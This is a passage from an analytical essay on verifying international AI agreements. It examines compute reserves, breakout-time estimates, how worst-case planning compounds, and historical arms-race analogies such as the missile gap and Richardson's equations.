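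In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a more exact test of distinguishability, based on four features: a technology's physical properties, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from civilian to military use. A warship is easy to distinguish because it has heavy guns and armour, and a shipyard cannot easily disguise one as a cargo vessel. Compute is hard to distinguish by nearly all of these features. Permitted and forbidden models run on identical chips, companies buy and install the chips in the same way for both, and an operator with fast enough connections between the chips could switch from one use to the other within days.

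Deployment is a partial exception, because training leaves a trace in a data centre's electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of work together, so the power they draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm without relying on the operator's honesty. In simulations where the operator claimed to be serving customers but did not disguise the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over a day, it detected at least 87 per cent of even the best-disguised runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took two to four times as much compute.

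A meter could thus show that a reserve was not training anything at the moment, but not whether a declared training run was really for safety research. It also could not show what the owner would do with the chips next month, and if they were idle, it would have nothing to measure.

Vaynman and Volpe's other dimension is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. This determines how much inspectors would learn that is unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or car industry, but inspectors inside a large data centre might see the secrets of hundreds of companies, and perhaps the army's. A technology whose military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones needs intrusive inspections, but if it is also highly integrated, states will not want to allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call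 this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

They examined 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much about American military and civilian spacecraft. A compute reserve could cause much the same argument, with one side pointing to its customers and the other to what the chips could do.

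### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same two dimensions and are more hopeful. They agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, filled with recognisable AI chips. They also argue that inspectors would learn little about anything else, since no economy could depend on a superintelligence that did not yet exist. States could reveal even less by keeping their training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

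In a 2025 RAND Corporation collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues), Vaynman and Volpe still placed AI in the dead zone. They rejected proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, arguing that inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data that no government or company would want to show.

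The two pairs of authors disagree partly because they have different inspections in mind. Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on finding enormous data centres from outside, while Vaynman and Volpe are thinking about examining the models. Looking for data centres is much less intrusive, but it can expose a superintelligence project only if no ordinary business needs a site as large. Companies already build the largest data centres for their customers, and a government could take one over without changing how it looks from above, whereas a new government complex in the desert would attract attention.

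Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that a superintelligence project would be harder to control if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the size of the training runs. Both changes have begun.

By 2025 several leading models had been trained across more than one data centre, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). This undermines any treaty that monitors only giant sites. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, a training run that needs 100,000 chips might use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled a harder case, in which a well-funded developer tries to avoid inspection by using many small sites with ordinary internet connections, and found that this could work for some runs above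 the limits that governments and researchers have proposed. The method wastes more compute as the number of sites grows, so the cost rises steeply for the largest models.

Rahman thinks a data centre big enough for the most advanced training is still impossible to hide, and a treaty could make evasion harder by tracking chips, examining company accounts and protecting whistleblowers. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, inspectors could lose the ability to detect the most advanced training runs by physical means within a decade.

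*Better algorithms.* Estimates that Rahman collected show that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability can fall sharply. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger Chinese model from the end of 2024, took less than a sixth of that. GPT-5, released in 2025, took only about three times as much as GPT-4 and was far more capable. Better algorithms explain only part of the improvement, because newer models also do more computing each time they answer a question. This is also a problem for inspectors, since it means that data centres that only serve customers contribute more to what AI can do.

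Progress in training efficiency enlarges a hedge even if nobody buys a chip. If training became three times as efficient every year, a rate invented for illustration, a reserve of 10,000 chips could two years later do what would take 90,000 today. A rival would have good reason to worry even if the owner truthfully said it had added no chips.

Katzke and Futerman are therefore right about the largest crash programmes, at least for now. Their argument is much less reassuring about hedges, which are smaller and sit among civilian equipment. They add that inspections need not be perfect, because each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race. But even a state that wanted restraint would need some way to tell a rival's reserve from the first stage of a breakout.

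### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The answer may change as AI improves. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, greater investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

Their model of computer security shows why. Suppose a system has *N* hidden flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them and the defender's is enough to find *D*, with each searching at random. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If neither *A* nor *D* is greater than *N*, the expected number of usable flaws is

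*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 that still work. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe get a similar result for invasions. A defending army with few troops leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit, but once it has enough to cover the whole front, further increases on both sides help the defender.

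AI that searches software for flaws could therefore make both countries less safe for a time and safer afterwards. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might find the same flaws for both sides, which would help the defender sooner, but that defenders would also have to find flaws faster than programmers created new ones. A government could not easily tell which stage it had reached, and so could not know whether a rival's new tools were mainly a danger to it.

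Jervis thought that the security dilemma grows worse as attack becomes easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a moderate advantage for attack is worst, because states then need large forces to deter each other, and the wars that still occur are large. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be short and relatively small. This argument may not apply to AI, because even a short contest could leave the loser permanently at the winner's mercy.

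Fearon doubts that AI could leave a nuclear-armed country helpless against a rival. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a great power. Even if AI made one country enormously richer, nuclear weapons would still protect its rivals. Only a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence could remove that protection, and he thinks both are unlikely.

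An attacker trying to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, because nobody can test such an attack in advance. Greater intelligence would not remove all the uncertainty. If a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the result. A defender can also add decoys, which are cheap and make the attacker's problem much harder. Missiles that change course unpredictably create similar difficulties for missile defence, and a country that lost confidence in its missiles could find other ways to deliver its weapons.

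Fearon concedes that a state that saw its deterrent weakening would probably build more weapons, which could be dangerous in itself. He also concedes that if only one side had AI that could break into its rival's military computers and protect its own, that side might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. Otherwise he guesses that AI will favour defence on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground and AI would make the fire against them more accurate.

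If Fearon is right, the United States and China both have a long tolerable lag, meaning either could finish far behind the other and still be safe. Neither would then need a large reserve or have much reason to fear the other's. But, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe.

### Where each hedge belongs

Jervis's four situations describe whole environments, but he sorted individual weapons into them by imagining that both sides relied on the same weapon. The table sorts AI hedges the same way, assuming that leaders think a small lead would be decisive.

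| | Breaking out has the advantage | Resisting or catching up has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to tell a hedge from a breakout** | Convertible data centres, idle chips, stored weights, standby research team, accelerated programme | Chip factories |
| **Easy to tell them apart** | Means of sabotage, if the rival can identify them | Hardened sites, with reservations |

Most of the hedges fall into the most dangerous group because they look like preparation for a breakout and would be just as useful for one. Chip factories are safer because they take years to build and equip, which gives a rival time to respond. If leaders came to accept Fearon's argument, the hedges in the top left would move to the right, because misinterpreting them would matter less, though they would be just as hard to interpret.

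The accelerated programme is probably the worst of these hedges. A state that trains the strongest model the treaty allows, as fast as it can, may only want to avoid falling behind, but every improvement also shortens its own breakout time. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons could be for. He had a rough idea of how many weapons defence required, but nobody has a comparable idea of how much AI a country needs.

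Sabotage tools are easier to interpret in principle, because they damage a rival's equipment and do nothing to help build a model. But software that breaks into a data centre to spy on it may look much like software meant to disable it, so a state that found such software in its own systems could not safely assume that its rival was only spying.

Hardened sites look like the most innocent hedge, but a data centre under a mountain could protect a breakout, especially if the other side was relying on sabotage to stop one. Mueller recommends protective measures partly because most of them give a state little power to attack others. Jervis was more cautious, noting that criminals can wear bulletproof vests too and that Hitler built a line of forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of central Europe would reconsider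 their foreign policies. The forts made it safer for Germany to threaten countries to its east. Backup power and better locks would be less worrying than a buried data centre, since they would do little to stop a determined government.

### The nuclear comparison: Japan's plutonium

States without nuclear weapons have hedged for decades under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty forbids them to build nuclear weapons but allows them to produce enriched uranium and plutonium for civilian use under IAEA inspection, so a country can come close to a bomb while obeying the rules.

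Japan is the best-known example. It has little domestic fuel, so it planned to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and use it as new fuel. Its programme to build reactors that would run mainly on plutonium failed, and most of its ordinary reactors closed after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so the plutonium accumulated. Japan now owns about 44 tonnes, with fewer than nine in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so even the stock in Japan could supply about a thousand.

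The innocent explanation is largely true, but insurance has also been part of Japanese thinking. An internal foreign ministry paper of 1969 recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical ability to make them. Japanese governments have consistently said they do not want such weapons. China is not fully reassured, and in 2015 one of its diplomats complained at the United Nations that the stockpile far exceeded Japan's legitimate needs.

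This history is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement. South Korea has pointed to Japan when seeking permission to extract its own plutonium, but no country has left the treaty because of the Japanese stockpile. Inspections help explain this. Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but it has few uses, so states can open their plants to inspectors without exposing the rest of their economies. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials in 1967 worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

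A rival would find a compute reserve harder to tolerate than Japan's plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal the container and check later that nobody has opened it, but they can't seal away chips that have to keep running for customers. Japan would also have to turn its plutonium into weapons before it could threaten anyone. And the United States has promised to protect Japan, which reduces its need for a bomb and reassures its neighbours that it will probably not build one. The United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them if an AI agreement fails, so each has more reason than Japan to keep its hedge ready for use.

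## How worst-case estimates on both sides feed each other

To decide how large a hedge to keep, a government must first estimate how quickly its rival could break out. Its analysts can seldom give one figure. They may think 24 months most likely but be unable to rule out 12. Many governments would, with good reason, plan for something close to 12. But the rival's planners would then see a larger hedge and plan more cautiously themselves.

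### Why planners use the frightening estimate

American planners risk more by underestimating China's speed than by overestimating it. An overestimate leads the United States to buy chips it did not need, but if planners underestimate China, it may reach superintelligence before anyone in Washington has started to respond.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, treated this kind of caution as a principle of nuclear planning. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he argued that planners must be conservative about both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions, and that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". At the time, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. By his figures, 400 would have been enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Much of the surplus was kept in case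 weapons were lost to a surprise attack or to Soviet defences.

Decision theory has a rule for how cautious to be. Let *u* be the cost of each month of breakout time that a planner wrongly counts on, and *c* the cost of each month that the planner wrongly writes off. Expected losses are smallest if the planner picks a breakout time that the rival has a probability of

*c* / (*c* + *u*)

of beating. If a month wrongly counted on costs nine times as much as a month wrongly written off, that probability is one in ten. So if analysts see a 10 per cent chance that China could break out in under 12 months, Washington should plan on 12, even though 24 is the likeliest figure.

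Poor information therefore makes plans more frightening, even if the best guess stays the same. If the analysts could have put only a 10 per cent chance on anything under 19 months, the same planner would have used 19 months.

The rule works only if the planner has counted all the drawbacks of hedging, including the danger of alarming a peaceful rival, which Richard Perle overlooked. Suppose this danger triples the loss from each month wrongly written off. The planner should then accept a one in four chance of being wrong instead of one in ten, and keep a smaller hedge. But the danger of provoking a rival is harder to estimate than the price of chips, so planners are likely to give it too little weight.

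### How caution compounds inside a government

An estimate passes through several people before it becomes policy, and each has a reason to make it a little more pessimistic. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that China would need 24 months. To be safe, the analyst reports a fifth less, or about 19. The head of the intelligence agency remembers past failures and takes off another fifth before briefing the government, which leaves about 15. The responsible minister takes off another fifth, and the country plans for about 12 months.

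Each of these people has acted reasonably, and each may think that theirs is the only safety margin. Together, their margins have led the government to plan on 51 per cent of its own best estimate (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With only one margin, it would have planned on 80 per cent.

Margins also multiply when analysts build an estimate out of parts. China's breakout time depends on how many chips it has hidden, how efficient its secret training methods are and how much of the work it has already done. For each, an analyst might assume a bad case that has a one-in-ten chance of being true. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them being that bad would be one in a thousand, making the combined estimate far more cautious than the analyst intended. The true chance is higher, because a government that hides chips would probably hide research too. But few ministers who receive the final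 figure would know how many bad cases went into it.

The engineer Eric Drexler writes in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders think about uncertainty differently, even within one government. He adds that secrecy makes this problem worse, because policy analysts cannot find out everything their own side knows about its rival.

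Caution does not have to compound, because analysts can report their best guess and their range separately and leave the minister to add a margin once. Officials who want an agreement may also shade the figures toward less caution. Office routine therefore partly determines whether a government plans on half its best estimate or four fifths of it, and that difference could decide whether an AI agreement lasts.

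### Why estimates of a rival's AI are so loose

The best models are often ones that outsiders have never used. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gives figures for how far the company's private work was ahead of its products. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released similar figures in November and suggested that companies use them to set common limits on development.

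The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 went through Kaplan's charts within hours. Its article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. On Anthropic's own index of ability, the September model scored 181.8 and the November model 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December, scored 179.4. A foreign government that judged Anthropic by its products would have been at least two months out of date. A secret state programme would be much harder to judge than Anthropic, which chose to publish.

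Counting chips would not settle how capable a rival's models are, either. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is a threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and thinks compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data.

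Outsiders had generally guessed that Anthropic used more compute than it did, so they had underestimated what a given number of chips could do. An American planner who had estimated how many chips China would need for a dangerous model would now have to lower that estimate, and a Chinese planner would have to do the same for the United States.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had spoken only of most models, so the strongest may have used more, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful abilities require. Nesov had estimated that training one family of Claude models took the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but he now guessed about 25,000. Intelligence agencies have better sources than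 a forum member, but they would have to make the same kind of inference about a rival's laboratories.

Even a planner with good access might not know what to measure. Kaplan and Pachocki both published pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that since the beginning of 2026 OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast as in the previous few years. Measured ability had not accelerated to match, and researchers disagree about why. A worst-case planner would assume that a leap in ability was coming.

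METR also sent evaluators into Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both the evaluators and the company's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign inspector would probably see less than METR did, and would trust the company less.

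### A race in which nobody breaks a rule

A simple calculation shows how loose estimates could undo an agreement. Its formula and figures are invented for illustration.

Let *T* be the best available estimate of a state's breakout time, and let *g* < 1 be the fraction of a rival's estimated breakout time that a cautious planner counts on. Let *D* be detection time and *L* the tolerable lag.

Suppose the rival breaks out. The planner expects it to finish after *g* × *T*(rival) months. The planner's own state notices after *D* months, starts its own programme and finishes at *D* + *T*(own). It is safe if it finishes no more than *L* months after the rival, so it needs

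*T*(own) ≤ *g* × *T*(rival) + *L* − *D*.

A state that fails this test can pass it by adding to its compute reserve, which also shortens its own breakout time. But its rival has to apply the same test and now faces an opponent that could break out sooner.

Suppose both states start with a breakout time of 24 months, the low end of the two to three years proposed in September 2026. Each takes two months to notice a breakout and could tolerate finishing six months behind. Each assumes the other's breakout time is half its best estimate, so *g* is 0.5. Washington calculates that it must be able to break out within 16 months (half of 24, plus 6, minus 2), and it adds chips until it can. With Washington at 16 months, Beijing needs to get down to 12. Washington responds by going to 10 and Beijing to 9, and both continue toward 8.

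In general, if *L* is greater than *D*, two equally cautious states that start high enough will settle at

(*L* − *D*) / (1 − *g*).

If breakout time is inversely proportional to compute, a fall from 24 months to 8 means each state has tripled its reserve. If both planners had instead counted on 80 per cent of their estimates, breakout times would have stopped falling at 20 months and reserves would have grown by a fifth.

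Suppose the agreement needs 12 months of warning between the discovery of a breakout and its completion, because diplomacy and sanctions take that long. Subtracting 2 months for detection leaves 6 months of warning in the first case and 18 in the second. The agreement therefore fails in the first case and survives in the second, although both start with the same treaty and the same best estimates. If the treaty limits training runs but not idle chips, neither side has broken a rule in either case.

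| Planners' caution | *L* (months) | *D* (months) | Where breakout times settle | Warning after detection | Growth in reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count on half | 6 | 2 | 8 months | 6 months | 3 times |
| Both count on four fifths | 6 | 2 | 20 months | 18 months | 1.2 times |
| One counts on half, the other on four fifths | 6 | 2 | 10 and 12 months | 8 and 10 months | 2.4 and 2 times |
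| Both count on half, but detection is slow | 2 | 6 | Zero | None | No limit |

In the third row, one nervous government is enough to ruin the agreement. Its rival is calmer and willing to count on most of its own estimate, but the nervous state keeps shortening its breakout time, so the calmer state has to do the same. In the last row, each state would notice a breakout so late that, even at its rival's speed, it could not finish its own system within its tolerable lag. Breakout times fall from 24 months to 8 and then to zero, at which point each state would have to keep a forbidden system finished and ready, and no agreement would be left.

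Better detection helps, but in the first case even instant detection would only just provide 12 months of warning. It helps more if states can tolerate a longer lag. If each state could tolerate finishing 14 months behind, neither would need to add any chips at the start, even if their planners counted on only half. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race, and leaders believe him, the slide need not begin.

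Under the formula, breakout times that shorten during a scare can also stay short after it passes. Suppose a scare makes both governments count on half until their breakout times have fallen to 10 months, and they then become confident enough to count on four fifths. Both easily pass the test at 10 months, and it doesn't require them to go back to 20. They might sell some idle chips to save money, but each would be reluctant to go first.

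Real governments have choices that the illustration leaves out. They could negotiate a cap on reserves, improve inspections or decide that the agreement is no longer worth keeping. They could also foresee the sequence and stop. A planner who understood that the other side would match any reserve might see less point in building one.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather, first described an arms race this way. He began the work while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War and published it in 1919. In his model, each country adds arms in response to the other's, cuts back as its own arms become a burden, and has some underlying grievance that makes it arm anyway. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, then

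rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *m*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *n*.

The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, *a* and *b* measure the burden of each country's own arms, and *m* and *n* are the grievances. The race stops by itself only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction, as Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) explain in *A critique of the Richardson equations*. Otherwise both countries keep arming without limit, or until something outside the model, such as a war, intervenes.

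For example, suppose each country sheds arms at a yearly rate of 20 per cent of its own stock. If each also adds arms at a rate equal to 10 per cent of the other's stock, the race settles down. If both add at 30 per cent, it never does. If one country reacts at 30 per cent and the other at 10, the race still settles, because the second country's weaker reaction offsets the first's stronger one, but it settles at a higher level. With grievance terms of 10 units a year on each side, the first country ends up with 500 units of arms and the second with 300, whereas two countries reacting at 10 per cent would have stopped at 100 each.

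The breakout illustration behaves much like Richardson's model when expressed in terms of reserves. When *L* equals *D*, a state that assumes its rival could break out in half the estimated time wants to be able to break out just as quickly, so it needs twice its rival's reserve. Two states cannot both have twice as much as the other, so their reserves keep doubling without end. When *L* is greater than *D*, the extra months restrain the buildup, as the burden of arms does in Richardson's model.

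An arms race can do damage even if it stops. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) distinguishes stability in Richardson's sense from strategic stability, which concerns whether either side has reason to attack. The two states that settled at 8 months were stable in Richardson's sense, but they had lost the warning time that made their agreement worth having.

Richardson's model has done poorly in empirical tests. He tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 and took the exponential growth he found as support. But as Smith notes, spending could grow in the same way if each alliance had its own arms lobby and ignored the other, or if both were responding to a third country. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, looked at twelve pairs of countries or alliances that scholars commonly regard as having had arms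 races. In most pairs, the two sides' spending levels were statistically independent. In the rest, the two sides' spending levels influenced each other, but not in the form Richardson proposed.

The most promising case was India and Pakistan, whose military spending between 1962 and 1997 fitted the equations fairly well. The fit seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Beckmann and colleagues tried the model on news data from the 1998 to 2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and found that one of its important predictions failed.

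These tests are less damaging than they look because the model is so vague. Richardson did not say whether *x* should be money, warheads or hostility, or how quickly countries should react, so a failed test may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong measure. A researcher who tries enough measures can also probably find one that fits. Smith concludes that the equations have been more useful for raising questions than for describing data. The breakout illustration deserves the same scepticism, because it can show that two cautious states could ruin an agreement without cheating, but not how likely they are to do so.

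Richardson described his equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think". In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) instead models states that choose how much to build and whether to attack, and whose arms accumulate. Two equal states may then build until neither could gain enough from a sudden burst of arming to make it worthwhile. Large stocks help to discourage a burst because it adds relatively little to them. AI reserves may not have the same effect, because an idle chip protects nobody until its owner has trained something on it, whereas a missile can deter an attack as soon as it is ready.

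### The missile gap

The best-known failure of worst-case estimates is the "missile gap", the name journalists and politicians gave to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten operational missiles in 1959 and could have 500 by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that Republicans had let the United States fall behind.

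In September 1961, satellite photographs led US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, still estimated about 50. Later research put the number of operational launchers at about four. The United States already had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines.

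The 1958 figure was an estimate of what Soviet industry could build if the government made a maximum effort, but many people treated it as a forecast of what the government would do. Soviet leaders had decided that their first missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and were waiting for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. An estimate of breakout time is easy to misread in the same way, because it also concerns what a state could do if it tried.

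This episode only partly supports the claim that worst-case planning drives races. Fear of Soviet missiles helped win support for a large American programme, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. But Kennedy's government made many of the decisions about their number after September 1961, when it knew that the missile gap had been imaginary. The exaggerated estimate may have helped start the programme, but the Air Force, Congress and domestic politics kept it going. A correction to an exaggerated estimate of a rival's compute reserve might likewise come too late to stop a government from enlarging its own.

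### McNamara's action and reaction

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more. American planners had no evidence that it intended to, but they could not rule it out, so the United States built up its own arsenal as insurance. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Soviet Union then responded with a build-up of its own, a pattern McNamara called an action-reaction phenomenon.

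McNamara applied the argument to missile defence. If the United States deployed a heavy nationwide system, he warned, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to increase its offensive forces enough to cancel the advantage. That June he had made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. But the speech also announced an American missile defence, as the title of the Department of Defense's press release, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), shows. The system was limited, and McNamara justified it mainly by the threat from China.

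The speech is valuable evidence because McNamara was describing decisions he had made. It is less reliable about Soviet motives, which he could only infer. He also had a reason to emphasise how each side reacted to the other, because he wanted to limit missile defence. The archive's documents also suggest that neither superpower would accept inferiority and that both sought an advantage. A state with those aims would have armed to some extent whatever its rival's planners did.

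### Wohlstetter's objection

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this whole account in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. If exaggerated estimates had driven the race, he reasoned, American forecasts should have been too high. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, made from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The actual number exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of the range in 42. American officials had exaggerated the threat in the late 1950s, but they then underestimated it for a decade.

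Spending did not fit a spiral either. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes a 1969 estimate that Soviet spending on strategic forces was $16 billion to $18 billion a year and rising sharply. US spending was $8 billion to $9 billion and had fallen. The study also quotes Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, on Soviet behaviour: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". It comes from an institute that favours nuclear modernisation and relies partly on interviews with officials who had supported it, but the spending figures are still hard to reconcile with a simple spiral.

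Wohlstetter's finding is strong evidence against the claim that American planners always assumed the worst, but much weaker evidence about Soviet planners. The Soviet Union was far behind at the start of the 1960s, and missiles take years to design and produce, so its large build-up later in the decade may have been a delayed response to that gap. In that case, American caution in 1961 could have caused the Soviet build-up that American forecasters then failed to predict.

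His count also leaves out the quality of weapons. During the debate over the strategic arms limitation talks (SALT), the New York Review of Books published a reply to this kind of argument. According to the reply, American officials from the late 1950s to the early 1970s reacted to a false alarm about a vast Soviet missile defence, and kept treating the worst case as the likely one. The United States could therefore underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build while overestimating the Soviet ability to stop American ones.

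The errors changed direction again in the 1970s. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examines the American fear that accurate new Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. Even if such an attack had been possible in theory, its outcome would have been highly uncertain, and many other American weapons would have survived to retaliate.

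An official American history completed in 1981 by Ernest May, John Steinbruner and others took a position between McNamara's and Wohlstetter's. It found that the superpowers influenced each other in complex ways and concluded that no sweeping theory fit the detailed sequence of events. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but acknowledged that each superpower followed the other's programmes with almost desperate attention.

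Worst-case planning seems able to start or enlarge a build-up, but the nuclear record does not show that it must. Governments can be too calm as well as too fearful, and a state may find it easier to hide a real programme after its rival has fallen for a false alarm. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon that found the Soviet Union responded to American technological advances, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its own arms industry. If China's chip industry worked the same way, its reserve would keep growing whatever the United States did, and American restraint would lengthen only the United States' own breakout time.

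## When fear alone makes a complying state leave

In the earlier example, Beijing put the chance that Washington was greedy at 46 per cent after the American build-up. Whether Beijing should then leave an AI agreement depends on how much it would lose if it complied while Washington broke out. If that loss is large enough, a state that wants the agreement to last can reasonably leave it even though neither side has broken a rule.

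### How much confidence restraint needs

Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state would cheat even if it were certain that its partner would not.

In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one restrained. The game is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. A state that is sure its partner will comply has no reason to cheat, so only doubt about the partner can break the agreement.

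Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, racing risks war, loss of control of the AI and dictatorship at home, so even winning would be worse than mutual restraint. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, shown here for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
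| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Each cell of their table gives both players' payoffs, and the table makes sense only if the first number is the column player's. If the first number were the row player's, as is usual, holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

If the rival holds back, a state gains 8 by doing the same, because it gets 10 instead of 2. If the rival races, a state that held back loses 1, because it gets 0 instead of 1. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worthwhile if 8*p* is at least 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. In general, the confidence a state needs is

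loss / (loss + gain),

where the gain is what it gets from holding back if its rival does too, and the loss is what it suffers from holding back if its rival races.

On these figures, Beijing could easily stay in the agreement, because it still saw a 54 per cent chance that Washington was a security seeker, far more than 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect.

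That conclusion depends heavily on the table's score of zero for being left behind. Katzke and Futerman say that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet they score it only one point below a mutual race. If being left behind is worth −50 and nothing else changes, the loss rises from 1 to 51, and the confidence Beijing needs to stay rises to 51/59, or about 86 per cent. Beijing would then leave. With 54 per cent confidence, it would leave if it valued being left behind at anything below about −8.

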